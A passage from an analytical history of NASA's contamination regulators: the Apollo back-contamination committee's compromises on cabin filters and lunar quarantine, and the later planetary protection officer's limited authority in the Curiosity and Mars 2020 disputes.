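The committee had limited formal powers, so a recommendation to delay would not have bound Paine. But he would have had to accept it or overrule the country's senior quarantine officials on a question of public health. Sencer mentioned the possibility without acting on it, which reminded Paine of that risk and gave him an easy way to avoid it.

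NASA acted on the letter quickly. Its spaceflight managers discussed it on 9 April, and Sam Phillips, the Apollo programme director, then ordered George Low, who managed the spacecraft project in Houston, to begin work at once. By 14 April Low had asked his staff to re-examine the filter, to find out whether air could flow from the capsule into the lunar module while the crew moved between the two, and to study a stronger hoisting ring that would let a ship lift the capsule with the men aboard. Gilruth also put Richard Johnston, an assistant known for getting things done, in charge of the LRL and all work on back contamination, with Gilruth's full authority.

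### Houston's position and the May settlement

Johnston presented MSC's case to the committee on 2 May. He said MSC considered the recovery questions already settled, then set out a plan that mostly tried to keep lunar material out of the capsule. The astronauts would vacuum their spacesuits in the lunar module, take them off and seal them in bags. During the transfer, oxygen flowing from the capsule toward the lunar module would hold back dust. On the 63-hour flight home, cabin air would pass repeatedly through canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorbed carbon dioxide and, according to MSC's tests, also trapped particles as small as microorganisms. MSC concluded that after these steps only the astronauts could carry contamination, and they would wear the garments.

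This argument had two weak points. First, an infected astronaut would keep exhaling into the cabin until he put on his respirator, and the ventilation system would carry some of that air outside. Second, according to NASA's 1970 press kit for Apollo 13, the canisters needed about 96 hours to remove essentially all of the original contamination, 50% longer than the flight home Johnston described. Filtering did start before the capsule left lunar orbit, but the 96-hour figure suggests his claim was somewhat optimistic.

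Johnston refused the other two measures. He called the filter unnecessary and undesirable, though MSC would keep studying it for later missions, and said hoisting the occupied capsule was too dangerous. Recovery crews would instead learn to limit contact between the cabin and the outside air.

The committee found the plan generally acceptable, at least for the first mission, but wanted more test results before it certified the procedures. It still wanted a filter from the second mission onward. It also asked for more attention to emergency landings, because contamination was more likely to escape if another ship had to pick up the capsule.

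The committee soon made another concession. On 19 May, while Apollo 10 was on its way to the Moon, members agreed with MSC by telephone to drop the filter requirement for Apollo 12, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*. Six weeks earlier, Sencer had asked for a definite requirement on all future missions. In the same phone call, the members also approved a plan to sterilise the capsule at the LRL.

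Part of the dust plan was dropped next. After testing the lunar module in lunar orbit, the Apollo 10 crew advised against taking off spacesuits inside it. The cabin was so cramped that an astronaut removing his suit could hit something fragile, such as a window. The committee accepted this advice as well. NASA's 1970 press kit lists the suits among the few items that would be moved to the capsule unbagged, although the astronauts would still brush them, scrape their boots and vacuum some of the equipment.

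### Whether a filter ever flew

NASA almost certainly never flew the filter. Apollo 11 went without one, and the May telephone agreement removed it from Apollo 12. The dispute seems to have continued after that agreement. Apollo Explorer reports that the committee was pressing for a filter again as NASA prepared Apollo 12, and that MSC was "unyielding" while its engineers continued to study the problem. In September 1969, Johnston wrote a memorandum about a requirement for the filter on command module 108, the Apollo 12 capsule, and on later capsules.

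The 1970 press kit describes the precautions for Apollo 13, even the kick an astronaut would give on the ladder to shake dust off his boots, but it does not mention a filter. NASA ended crew quarantine after Apollo 14, which removed the reason for a filter.

For Apollo 12, MSC and the committee agreed to replace the garments with clean flight suits and face masks, provided nobody was ill on the way home.

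### Overridden or sensible

The committee did not get the two measures it cared about most, in large part because time was short. With a hundred days left, designing, testing and fitting a new filter would have been hard, and the committee had already said it would not delay the launch. MSC was partly responsible for the shortage of time. The committee had first raised the idea of a filter two years before October 1968, when it asked for energetic work on one with nine months left before launch. MSC spent much of the time reviewing whether it needed a filter, and by spring 1969 it was too late to fit one for Apollo 11.

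Elliott Levinthal, a Stanford researcher on a NASA planetary biology subcommittee, conceded in a letter to Paine of 9 June that the risk was very low (Levinthal, 1969). He wrote that the subcommittee had criticised NASA for failing to make "incremental efforts" that would have made the system much more reliable.

The committee's choice is easier to defend than its losses suggest. A filter would have blocked dust at only one of the two openings, while reducing dust in the cabin left less to escape through either. Dust control and training could also be ready by July, and they put nobody at risk of drowning. Sencer's letter led to the study of the air current and may have hastened Johnston's appointment, though MSC had offered stricter dust control before he wrote. Weighing safety against the schedule was also consistent with the 1967 release plan, in which the Interagency Committee on Back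 Contamination had undertaken to satisfy the regulatory agencies' requirements "without undue hardship on NASA".

The committee probably made a reasonable trade for Apollo 11, accepting a small risk that it could not easily have removed in time in return for some real precautions. Its retreat over Apollo 12 is harder to defend. In May 1969 NASA planned to launch that mission on 13 September, which left almost four months, and it eventually flew in November. If the committee was right in April to require the filter on every later flight, it had little reason to drop the requirement six weeks later, before anyone had brought back a lunar sample that might have shown the filter was unnecessary.

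## How Apollo quarantine was run and ended

The Apollo 11 capsule vented cabin air and its hatch was opened in the Pacific before the crew reached Houston. The Lunar Receiving Laboratory could still contain any contamination that remained on the crew, inside the capsule or in the boxes of rock. In 1967, the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination had established how it would decide when to release the crew, the capsule and the rocks.

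### The rules for releasing the crew

The astronauts' 21-day quarantine period was counted from their exposure to lunar material, not from splashdown. A physician, William Carpentier, and a technician, John Hirasaki, joined them in the trailer on the recovery ship and, according to Apollo Explorer, stayed in quarantine with them.

Under the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination's release plan, an illness would extend a patient's quarantine only if doctors could not readily explain it. If they traced it to an Earth infection, or found that it was not infectious, the patient could probably leave on time. Doctors in Texas might have mistaken a cold caught in Florida for a lunar disease, and NASA kept the crew apart from most people for three weeks before launch partly to avoid that confusion.

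Under the plan, laboratory workers might also have to join the astronauts in quarantine if a sealed cabinet broke badly and released suspect lunar material. The committee warned that this could prolong the astronauts' quarantine, since the newly exposed workers might infect them.

Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck*, a report on later archival research, says that the laboratory's emergency procedures for fires and medical problems involved breaking isolation. A life-threatening lunar disease could therefore have been the reason an astronaut was moved from quarantine to a hospital.

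### Testing the lunar material

The samples had to pass a different test. *Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, by Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, describes the aim as finding any agent that might infect or poison plants, people or other animals, and clearing the samples in about 30 days. According to Apollo Explorer, technicians would look for living organisms under the microscope, then expose a variety of plants and animals to lunar material. The animals included mice, quail and fish.

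The committee expected nothing to grow and nothing to sicken. It also set out what would happen otherwise:

| Result | What the laboratory had to find out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing grew, and no animal or plant suffered | Whether the data were valid and reliable | The committee would recommend release |
| Something grew but harmed nothing | Whether it was a harmless Earth organism | Release if it was; otherwise more testing or release under conditions |
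| An animal or plant suffered, but nothing grew | Whether sterilised lunar material had the same effect | Release if the cause was a poison; otherwise more testing |
| An animal or plant suffered, and something grew | Whether the organism was from Earth, harmless and not the cause | Release if so; otherwise more testing, or release of sterilised samples only |

Sterilised lunar material served as the control. Sterilising dust with heat or chemicals would kill organisms but leave many poisons intact, so if sterilised dust made a quail as ill as untreated dust did, the cause was probably chemical. The laboratory could recognise Earth organisms by comparing anything it grew with microbes collected before the flight from the spacecraft, its equipment and the astronauts. A common, harmless microbe that staff could not find again in a duplicate sample would also suggest contamination on Earth.

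The extra testing had no time limit. Staff would expose more species, visiting specialists could help in Houston, and approved American laboratories could study the cultures. The committee thought this testing was very unlikely to happen.

It also listed constraints to keep the tests from falsely detecting "lunar pathogens", but none to keep them from clearing a sample that contained one. This emphasis is understandable, because technicians would certainly bring Earth microbes near the samples and lunar microbes were improbable. But a false alarm would mostly delay science, while a missed organism might do irreversible harm.

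### How much of the Moon to test

Lunar material used in the quarantine tests was unavailable to geologists. For this reason, Wolf Vishniac argued in 1967 that the quarantine should test only for infectious organisms. It only had to establish whether the material could infect something on Earth, and a smaller set of tests could do that. Scientists could investigate later, with their own samples, whether the Moon had life.

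The committee estimated that an acceptable set of tests would use 1.2 kg, or 5% of the sample, which implies that it expected the crew to bring back 24 kg. Apollo 11 returned about 22 kg, so 1.2 kg would have been closer to 5.5%. Vishniac had worried about a much smaller sample. If the astronauts had been forced to leave early with 2 kg, the same tests would have used 60% of it.

His narrower test could miss an organism that infected no animal or plant but still did damage, for instance by outgrowing the plankton in seawater. The 1967 plan kept a partial defence against this, because an organism that nobody could identify would hold up unconditional release even if it had harmed nothing.

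Testing a small fraction of the sample also limits what a negative result can show. Suppose lunar organisms occurred in separate clumps scattered at random through the sample. Testing a random 5% would miss a single clump 95% of the time, and would miss all of ten clumps about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The sample would need 59 clumps for the laboratory to have a 95% chance of testing at least one, and the organism would still have to grow or cause illness to be noticed. A negative result was good evidence against widespread life on the Moon, but much weaker evidence against the few microbes in a sheltered spot that James Goddard had asked about in 1965.

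### Dust, a glove and an autoclave

The first box of samples reached the laboratory shortly before noon on 25 July 1969, and Apollo Explorer records that the second followed that afternoon. A roll of film caused the most direct exposure to lunar soil the same day.

The ICBC had expected film to leave quarantine quickly. Its plan let staff print the pictures through the biological barrier with an optical printer, or sterilise the film with ethylene oxide gas if the gas failed no more than once in 10,000 times. According to Apollo Explorer, Buzz Aldrin had dropped one film magazine on the Moon, and when a photo technician in Houston picked it up, it covered his hand in black dust. The technician decontaminated himself with a five-minute shower. CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms* (2023) adds that he found a note from Aldrin about dropping the magazine while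 trying to clean the film, and that four other workers were also exposed to the dust.

On 1 August a glove ruptured in the vacuum system used for handling samples, sending two technicians into quarantine. On 5 August a leak in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, exposed four more people to lunar material.

These three incidents exposed eleven people. Deccan Herald reports that 24 workers were exposed in the weeks after the crew's return. If the counts are comparable, more than half of the exposures came from other failures.

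### What the committee did before release

The ICBC met on 10 August and reviewed the first biological results. It found no sign of an infectious agent and agreed to release the astronauts and their companions at 1 a.m. on 11 August, a day earlier than planned. It also recommended that doctors monitor them until the samples had been cleared.

After a last medical examination, the astronauts left quarantine at 9 p.m. on 10 August, four hours before the agreed time of 1 a.m. This was about an hour short of three weeks after Neil Armstrong had stepped onto the Moon. According to NASA's mission report, they were in a radiation counter that day, after their release.

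Nobody in quarantine had fallen ill, but the release may not have followed the 21-day rule. The technicians from the glove accident had been inside for nine or ten days, and the people from the autoclave leak for five or six. Apollo Explorer's account suggests that they left with the crew. If so, none of them had served three weeks from their own exposure, which for the autoclave group would have meant staying until 26 August. The committee had foreseen that exposed laboratory workers might prolong the astronauts' stay, but it shortened the stay by a day.

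The crew were also released long before the tests had finished. Planners had allowed 50 to 80 days for the full biological protocols, and the samples stayed in quarantine until 12 September, 49 days after the first box arrived. A slow-growing organism could have shown up in the test animals or plants while the astronauts were meeting crowds in American cities. Medical surveillance might have caught a sick astronaut then, but it could not have undone any spread that had already happened.

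### Why the Apollo 14 crew went into quarantine

In January 1970 the committee reviewed the results from Apollo 11 and 12. Conditions on the Moon had probably stayed the same for billions of years, and members now thought quarantine unnecessary. Apollo Explorer reports that after a long discussion they agreed to recommend that NASA's Administrator stop quarantining crews. They wanted to keep the biological tests and the containment of samples in the laboratory, partly because the barriers also kept the rocks clean.

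The Space Science Board, which had first urged quarantine on NASA in 1960, was more cautious. Apollo 13, due to fly in two months, was going to the lunar highlands, and both earlier crews had landed on the dark plains called maria, so at its February meeting the board saw no reason to drop quarantine for the mission. It agreed that later crews could go without quarantine unless their landing sites seemed different enough to require it.

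An advisory board without regulatory powers had therefore given stricter advice than the committee on which the regulators sat. The committee's more lenient advice could still have been reasonable, since its members had new evidence from two sites, and a good regulator should be willing to end a precaution that has lost its purpose. The board objected that two similar sites are a poor guide to a third, different one.

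Apollo 13 never landed, and NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because the crew was to take a deep core sample, which might differ from surface material. Apollo Explorer cites a memorandum on the subject, dated 16 July 1970, from J. W. Humphreys, head of space medicine in the Office of Manned Space Flight, to the director of the Apollo programme. The decision seems to have come from inside NASA, after the ICBC had recommended ending crew quarantine and the board had left room for exceptions.

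Alan Shepard, Edgar Mitchell and Stuart Roosa were the last astronauts to be quarantined after returning from the Moon, in February 1971. Nothing harmful turned up. On 26 April George Low, by then NASA's acting Administrator, signed the decision to end quarantine. Low had gone to Atlanta in 1967 to negotiate a quicker release of the samples. Headquarters sent the decision to MSC's director on 10 May, which may be why a National Academies timeline dates it to May. The Apollo 15 astronauts, who flew that July, were not quarantined, but the ICBC kept operating through Apollo 17.

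### Degroot's case against the quarantine

Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, later studied the archives and concluded that the quarantine would have failed. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023), he contrasts the programme's weaknesses with NASA's assurances to policy makers and an anxious public that its safeguards were impermeable.

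Much of Degroot's evidence predates the launch. CTV News, which quotes his paper at length, reports that an examination in October 1968 found 82 problems with the laboratory, and a review in December found about 140 deficiencies. Gloves on the cabinets cracked and leaked under the pressure difference. Early in 1969 the autoclaves kept filling with water. A 30-day test with mock lunar samples in March and April produced results that Degroot calls "alarming".

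The outside agencies knew about many of these faults. Apollo Explorer reports that advisers from the regulatory agencies inspected the laboratory in February 1969 and found faulty equipment, too few technicians, incomplete training and deficient biological protocols. The rehearsal that began on 3 March exposed scores of faults, most of them minor. MSC had dealt with most of the outstanding questions by the committee's meeting on 5 June, and the committee certified the laboratory.

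Degroot doubts that the repairs were enough. He writes, in a passage quoted by IFLScience, that officials had warned for almost a year that the autoclaves urgently needed fixing, and that there had not been time to get them ready. The leak of 5 August, which came from an autoclave two months after certification, supports his view.

He also criticises the decision to design the laboratory around the bacterium that causes bubonic plague, which is deadly but does not form the spores that help some bacteria survive extreme conditions. In 1968 John Hodge, who led a NASA inspection of the laboratory, suggested testing it with *Coxiella burnetii*, the cause of Q fever, which survives much harsher conditions. The test would have been more realistic, but a leak could have sickened thousands of NASA employees just before the first landing. NASA dropped the idea, and the ICBC also advised against it.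 That was a reasonable decision, but it left the laboratory untested against the kind of organism most likely to escape.

Degroot also charges that officials reassured the public about a system they privately distrusted. According to CTV News, he found that federal officials privately agreed that the missions would release lunar microbes if any existed. Deccan Herald reports that the scientists at the 1964 conference had considered quarantine necessary but probably futile. They hoped at best to delay an organism's escape until someone developed a countermeasure. NASA nonetheless told the public that it could protect the planet, and Degroot writes that the containment failures in the summer of 1969 were "largely hidden from the public".

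In Deccan Herald, Jordan Bimm, a historian of science at the University of Chicago, called the quarantine an example of "planetary protection security theatre". John Rummel, who served two terms as NASA's planetary protection officer, said that if there had been lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast". Nick Benardini, who held the post when the article appeared, replied that NASA had learned a lot since Apollo, was building protections in from the start and would communicate the risks openly.

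Degroot's claim that any lunar microbes would probably have escaped is best supported by the recovery at sea, where the capsule's air and interior were exposed to the ocean without any barrier. The evidence from the laboratory is somewhat weaker, because after the glove and autoclave accidents staff noticed the failure and quarantined the people exposed, which left a second barrier in place. His bolder claim, quoted by CTV News, that the protocol would have "accelerated" the release of lunar microorganisms has much less support, at least if the alternative was no quarantine at all, because the crew would then have gone straight home to their families and the rocks straight to ordinary laboratories.

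### Whether the regulator was independent and whether containment worked

Degroot's study is mainly about containment, so its findings do not amount to a judgment on the ICBC. An independent regulator can approve a system that fails. Even if the Public Health Service had owned the laboratory and held an absolute veto, the gloves might still have cracked, because nobody in 1969 had experience of containing lunar dust in a vacuum chamber. NASA could have built a sound laboratory without an outside committee, given enough time and a sincere wish to do so.

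The absence of illness is no evidence that containment was good or that the committee stood up to NASA. The Moon had no organisms, so there would have been no lunar epidemic even if containment had failed completely. Degroot, quoted by Deccan Herald, says the protocol looked like a success "only because it was not needed". The astronauts would also have stayed healthy whether the committee gave in to NASA on everything or won every dispute.

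Moon dust tested containment because its escape revealed a leak whether or not it carried anything alive. It blackened a technician's hand on the first day, and it got through or around the barriers several more times within two weeks. A microbe might have been harder to stop, since it could multiply after escaping and would not have left a visible stain.

Historians disagree about how independently the committee acted when it and NASA wanted different things. Mangus and Larsen (2004) conclude in *Lunar Receiving Laboratory Project History* that people worried about lunar organisms gained, through the ICBC, the most influence over how the laboratory was designed and run. Apollo Explorer agrees that the committee could impose requirements, but finds that it yielded at least as much as the engineers did on biological containment.

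Both accounts can be right, because the committee had the most influence while the laboratory was being planned and lost influence as the launch approached. Vishniac complained to the president of the National Academy of Sciences that Apollo was moving at a pace "which we cannot stop". Some of the committee's representatives took their worries to the press, which would have been much riskier for NASA employees.

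NASA kept control of the daily work of quarantine. NASA slides by two participants list four quarantine control officers, all on the staff of MSC's medical directorate. However, a Department of Agriculture scientist, Charles Walkinshaw, helped assess the plant tests in the March rehearsal and co-wrote the account by Taylor and colleagues.

The ICBC's executive secretary, Colonel John Pickering, also worked for NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, and his two roles were hard to separate. He received the critical reports that Agriculture and Interior wrote after their inspections in February 1969. In June he assured reporters that NASA had worked closely with the committee on facilities and procedures well beyond the state of the art.

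## The planetary protection officer inside NASA's science directorate

The ICBC stopped work after Apollo 17, and no committee of outside agencies replaced it. That left contamination control at NASA to the planetary quarantine officer, a post dating from the 1960s. This officer had dealt with outbound robotic spacecraft while the ICBC dealt with returning astronauts. Lawrence Hall, who held the post during Apollo, was on loan from the Public Health Service and so had another employer to go back to. NASA later renamed the post planetary protection officer. Catharine Conley, the microbiologist who held it during the disputes over the Curiosity and Mars 2020 rovers, worked for NASA.

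The National Academies found that, since Apollo, NASA had housed planetary protection mainly in the Science Mission Directorate (SMD) and its predecessors. SMD funds and runs NASA's science missions. The planetary protection officer stayed in SMD until 2017, when NASA moved the post to its safety office.

### What the officer could refuse to sign

Planetary protection was formally the Administrator's responsibility. According to a May 2017 NASA briefing, the Administrator had delegated it to the head of the science directorate because that directorate flew all the missions to other planets. The head in turn delegated much of the work. NASA's *Biological Contamination Control for Outbound and Inbound Planetary Spacecraft* (1999), a directive still in force in 2016, describes the planetary protection officer as the "designee" of the directorate's head. An earlier version, reproduced by SpaceRef,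 also routed exceptions to the Administrator through the head of space science.

NASA's 2011 rules let the planetary protection officer set a mission's category, approve its protection plans and reports, and accept or reject requests to deviate from the standard methods, though some deviations also needed approval from the head of the directorate. NASA tied these documents to the formal reviews that decide whether a project can continue, so a refusal could delay a mission years before launch. Shortly before launch, the officer had to certify that the mission had met its requirements. A mission bringing material back to Earth needed further certification before it started back, before it entered the atmosphere, and before anyone released the material.

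Each certificate also had to confirm that NASA had considered the relevant regulatory agencies' recommendations and met any legal requirements. NASA therefore had to consider the health and agriculture agencies' advice, but did not have to follow it unless a statute required it to.

The officer certified launches to both the directorate's head and the Administrator, but nothing in the directive explicitly required a mission to have the certificate before launching. Edward Weiler, who then ran the directorate, signed the 2011 rules, whose stated purpose was to enable the directorate's head to carry out his or her own responsibilities. An officer who refused to certify a launch would have been refusing her superior, and could probably have held out only with the Administrator's support.

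### A small office and its advisers

From 2006 the office had $2 million to $2.5 million a year, according to the National Academies, and about half of that paid for research by outside scientists. It typically had no more than two civil servants, plus occasional consultants and contractors. NASA's *NAC Science Committee July 2012 Minutes* (2012) record a budget of about $5 billion for the whole directorate in 2012, so the office received roughly 0.05 percent. In several years NASA funded no new research proposals on planetary protection, and missions had to do their own studies. The Academies thought that project offices might have known more about contamination on their own missions than the PPO did.

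A planetary protection subcommittee of outside experts warned in 2012 that the office had too little staff and money to do its job. The shortage did not necessarily reflect hostility toward the office. John Grunsfeld, then head of the directorate, said at the meeting where the warning was presented that his own staff had fallen to 201 from perhaps 320 ten years earlier.

The subcommittee was the officer's main source of independent support. According to NASA's *NAC Planetary Protection Subcommittee*, it reviewed policies, plans and the categories proposed for each destination. Near the end of its existence, its chair and five other members all came from universities. But it had no direct channel to the people who ran missions. In NASA's *Science Committee Dec 2013 minutes* (2013), Conley explained that its advice went to the Science Committee of the NASA Advisory Council, then to the Administrator,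 and only then to her. An earlier version of the subcommittee had reported directly to the council.

The subcommittee was also not fully separate from the officer. NASA's *NAC Planetary Protection Subcommittee* (2008) lists Conley as the subcommittee's executive secretary, so for a time she helped run the body that reviewed her office. A policy adviser at headquarters later took over the role. The subcommittee's authority to meet or appoint members lapsed from time to time, and its last listed meeting was in June 2016.

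### One employer for the missions and their certifier

The National Academies called the arrangement an "inherent conflict of interest" because the official who resolved disputes over planetary protection was also directly responsible for the science missions. If the officer demanded an extra round of cleaning, it took money and time from a mission that this official had promised to deliver. NASA even listed Conley under the Planetary Science Division, which was in charge of the directorate's planetary missions.

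In 2009 the Academies urged NASA, in a report on Mars samples, to place the officer where there would be no conflict with science and mission work. In 2013 the agency's chief engineer, chief technologist and chief scientist reviewed its advisory structure, found the post and its subcommittee inconsistent with the rest, and recommended a closer look. NASA nonetheless kept the officer in the science directorate for another four years.

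The placement had a managerial rationale. At the July 2012 meeting, when the Science Committee discussed a Senate proposal to move weather satellites to NASA's budget, committee member Noel Hinners objected to any arrangement in which one organisation sets requirements that another must carry out and pay for. According to the minutes, whoever builds a mission has to be able to trade cost, schedule, feasibility and risk against one another. A project manager could make the same argument about spore counts, but a contamination regulator exists partly to keep some risks from being traded in this way.

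The better argument is that scientists looking for life have their own reasons to want a clean spacecraft. Conley told the radio programme Science Friday, in *Mars Rover May Be Contaminated with Earth Microbes* (2012), that it would waste taxpayers' money to carry organisms from Florida to Mars and then discover them there. NASA's planetary protection office also said that more sensitive instruments need better contamination control. There is some evidence that this shared interest helped keep spacecraft clean. Conley said that Curiosity carried about as many organisms as each of the much smaller rovers before it, and she credited techniques developed at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre in California that built the rovers.

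The shared interest doesn't extend to every mission. Curiosity was looking for places where life could have existed, not for living organisms, so its scientists had less to lose from a few microbes than a later team searching for life. A clean outbound spacecraft also does little to protect people on Earth from whatever comes back.

### Curiosity's drill bits

Under Curiosity's planetary protection plan, the rover's three drill bits were to travel to Mars in a sterile box, and the robot arm would take them out one at a time after landing. About six months before the launch on 26 November 2011, engineers opened the box and mounted one bit in the drill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If the Mars rover finds water, it could be H2 ... uh oh!* (2012), they feared that a rough landing could damage the mechanism for loading bits. With one bit already mounted, the rover could still drill if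 that happened. Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup* adds that the team tested all the bits for organic contamination before launch. The work departed from the plan, although it took place in very clean conditions.

NASA's procedures required the team to consult Conley before opening the box, but the team did not. Accounts differ on when she found out. Shortly after the launch, she said the project had asked permission to deviate only "several months ago". The Los Angeles Times reported the following September that she had learned shortly before the launch, when it was too late to fix the problem. That same week, she told Science Friday that her office had heard a little late, but soon enough to take care of everything. All three accounts are consistent with her learning after the box was opened and before 1 November, when she had the mission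 reclassified.

Curiosity's original category would have let it explore a region with ice or water, but required sterilising the parts that would touch the surface, including the drill bits. The new category let the rover touch Mars only where there was no ice or water. According to Scientific American, this meant avoiding any site known to have either within a metre of the surface. Scientists did not expect either at that depth in Gale Crater, the landing site near the equator, so the change ruled out little that the mission had planned to do.

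Curiosity met the terms of its new category because NASA had changed the category after the project departed from its plan. Conley could therefore say truthfully that the rover had violated no planetary protection requirement, but she also told the Los Angeles Times, "It is not responsible for us not to follow our own rules."

David Lavery, the programme executive at headquarters, defended the decision as a calculated risk. Engineers had weighed a small chance of meeting water against the chance of never drilling a hole. That was a sensible comparison, and Conley herself accepted that unsterilised bits were reasonable at Gale Crater, but she objected that the project had made the comparison without her. The scientists would also have borne the consequences of a wrong guess. Conley planned to convene a panel of experts if Curiosity found ice, to decide whether the rover could approach it,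 and John Rummel, her predecessor, joked that NASA would probably tell the rover to turn around.

By the time of the reclassification, 25 days before launch, the officer had few options. The mission was already two years late and cost $2.5 billion, and the next launch window was 26 months away. Refusing to certify the mission over one drill bit would have been about as hard as delaying Apollo 11 over a ventilation filter. She instead restricted where the rover could go.

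Minutes published by NASA (2012) show that in March 2012 the subcommittee asked for a report on the mission's lessons while the mission team was still together. The report existed by December 2013, when Hinners said it contained many relevant recommendations on planetary protection. The subcommittee had also told NASA in 2012 to involve the officer in Mars planning from the beginning.

### Three years of argument over Mars 2020

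NASA gave its next Mars rover, Mars 2020, authority to proceed in 2013. The rover would seal Martian samples in tubes for a later mission to bring to Earth.

The administration had not committed to returning samples, and until August 2017 NASA officials were under orders not to mention the possibility. The National Academies trace the dispute partly to this restriction. Officially, Mars 2020 was a repeat of Curiosity with new instruments and a store of samples that someone might later collect. Conley regarded it as the first leg of a sample return, which put the sampling equipment in the strictest category. The project also had a budget limit of $2.1 billion, including the rocket, and instructions to reuse as much of Curiosity's design as possible.

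The two sides agreed that the parts touching the samples had to be extremely clean, but disagreed about how to clean them and how to prove they were clean. Conley's office wanted those parts to match the Viking landers of the 1970s, which NASA had sterilised with dry heat before launch. The project replied that baking the whole spacecraft would probably ruin hardware inherited from Curiosity, and that a redesign would cost too much. The scientists had a strong interest in a clean rover, but heat would also drive organic vapours out of the spacecraft's materials, and these could contaminate the rover, whose instruments were sensitive to tiny traces of organic carbon.

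The engineers proposed a contamination budget instead. They would set a total for the whole system and divide it among the parts, so that each part could be treated in the way that suited it. They would bake the sample tubes at 350°C and clean other parts with chemicals, gases or gentler heat. They would use measurements and computer models to work out how much contamination could still reach a sample.

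Much of the argument was about how much contamination to allow in each sample. The project first offered fewer than ten culturable spores per sample. After more discussion, the limit became one viable organism per sample, which Conley's office eventually accepted. This was much stricter, since most living microbes don't form spores or grow in a laboratory dish. Conley also endorsed an expert panel's recommended limit on organic carbon, with a target of 10 parts per billion and a ceiling of 40.

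Her office still objected to the project's approach on three grounds:

- It did not make the sample hardware as clean as Viking had been after sterilisation.
- The budget might leave out some sources of contamination.
- Computer models of moving air, which the project used to predict where particles would go, could not be applied to organisms.

The project calculated that it would come in under the limit on viable organisms by a factor of more than 16,000. The calculation relied partly on the kind of modelling the officer disputed, which makes the margin less reassuring. The mission's own programme executive at headquarters told the Academies that several groups of outside reviewers had found the approach credible and compliant. The Academies wanted the planetary protection office to assess the modelling further before future missions relied on it.

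The argument ran from about mid-2013 to mid-2016, when headquarters ended it by approving the contamination budget over Conley's objections. She lost on the method and on what would count as proof, but the project did tighten its limit from ten culturable spores to one viable organism, and it baked the tubes.

### What the engineers complained of

Project staff complained about more than the cost of cleaning. NASA engineers derive the detailed specifications for each part from a short list of top-level requirements set by headquarters. A requirement that arrives after they have designed the part can force them to start again. The National Academies found that the planetary protection office had issued requirements by letter, email or word of mouth on both Mars 2020 and Europa Clipper, a spacecraft built to fly past Jupiter's moon Europa. In extreme cases, the office had rejected a project's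 documents without specific guidance on what would be acceptable. Some of the requirements did not seem to have a solid scientific basis.

NASA's rules required Europa Clipper to keep the chance of contaminating an ocean below 1 in 10,000. To calculate that chance, engineers had to combine the probabilities that the spacecraft would crash, that microbes would survive the radiation, and that a survivor would get through the ice to the water. In a letter of September 2016, the planetary protection officer set the last probability at 1, so the ice could not lower the calculated risk, although the best estimate of its age was millions of years.

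The figure is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the officer had also required the mission to protect Europa forever. Suppose, for illustration, that the ice at any given spot sinks into the ocean once in 20 million years. The chance of this within the next 1,000 years is about 1 in 20,000, which would meet the limit even if no parts were cleaned. With no end date, the ice is bound to sink eventually. So the engineers' main disagreement was with the period of protection, and the Academies had recommended 1,000 years in 2012. How long to protect another world is a matter of policy as well as biology, and an official with a staff of two was poorly placed to settle it in a letter.

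In the officer's defence, NASA's written rules had gaps for new kinds of mission, and somebody had to fill them. She could hardly have published requirements for a sample return that the agency was not allowed to discuss. The project teams had also accepted informal instructions for years, and the Academies criticised both sides for it. The review panel knew the engineers' side well, as its members included Scott Hubbard, once NASA's "Mars Czar", and Mark Saunders, who had led the agency's office for independent programme assessment. Their backgrounds may help explain the panel's attention to engineering procedure, but the late and unwritten requirements would have been a fault under any regulator.

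### The 2018 review on disputes and placement

NASA already had a procedure for taking such disagreements to senior managers, who hear both positions and decide knowing the risks. On Mars 2020, nobody used it until late in the dispute. On Europa Clipper, the officer and the project both seemed to believe that a project had no right to contest the officer's numbers. The National Academies concluded that officials had delayed unnecessarily on Mars 2020 and called the delay a "troubling symptom" of either a gap in NASA's policy or a failure to use the policies it had.

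The delay left the engineers without a settled requirement for three years and weakened the officer's position as the design became harder to change. But using the procedure sooner would not have been enough while the post stayed in the science directorate, because the official responsible for resolving the dispute also had to deliver a rover on a fixed budget. The review therefore supported the move to the safety office, which had a working procedure for disputes and no missions of its own. It also suggested that the Administrator's office might be a better place for planning that involved other agencies, private companies and human flights to Mars.

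The review recommended that NASA study ESA, whose planetary protection officer works in a department for product assurance and safety. ESA's project managers also have more freedom than NASA's to decide how to meet a requirement. An agency can therefore make its officer more independent of the missions while giving the officer less say over engineering methods, which would address the main complaints of both sides.

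### The five questions in 2016

| Question | Position of the PPO in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays? | The science directorate, whose head the officer represented |
| Who sets the standard? | The officer, drawing on COSPAR and the Academies, but headquarters could settle a contested requirement |
| Who sees the evidence? | The officer, who could inspect sites, read project documents and test the hardware |
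| Who can stop the mission? | The officer could withhold approvals, but had no express power to stop a launch |
| Who settles disputes? | The directorate's head, with the Administrator above |

The PPO had better access to evidence than the ICBC, which depended on NASA's laboratory. Conley told Science Friday that she took the final samples from the Phoenix Mars lander herself on the day it launched. But her right to inspect was useful only when she knew what to inspect, and nobody told her when the engineers opened Curiosity's box of drill bits.

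In disputes, the officer had less power than the ICBC's outside members. The Surgeon General could take up a quarrel on behalf of his representatives, and NASA could not dismiss him. The directive did let the officer bypass the directorate, because she also certified missions to the Administrator. But she would have had to appeal against her own superior and ask the Administrator to hold up a mission that he was paying for.

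## The planetary protection officer in NASA's safety office

In July 2017 NASA announced that the planetary protection officer would move from the Science Mission Directorate (SMD) to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance (OSMA), the headquarters office that writes and checks safety rules for NASA's missions. The officer would still work for NASA but would no longer report to the person who had promised to deliver the spacecraft under review. OSMA also held technical authority, a power NASA had created after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

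### What the Columbia investigators recommended

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had made a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through it on the return. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights. The design rules did not allow this, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and managers had come to treat foam strikes as damage to repair between flights.

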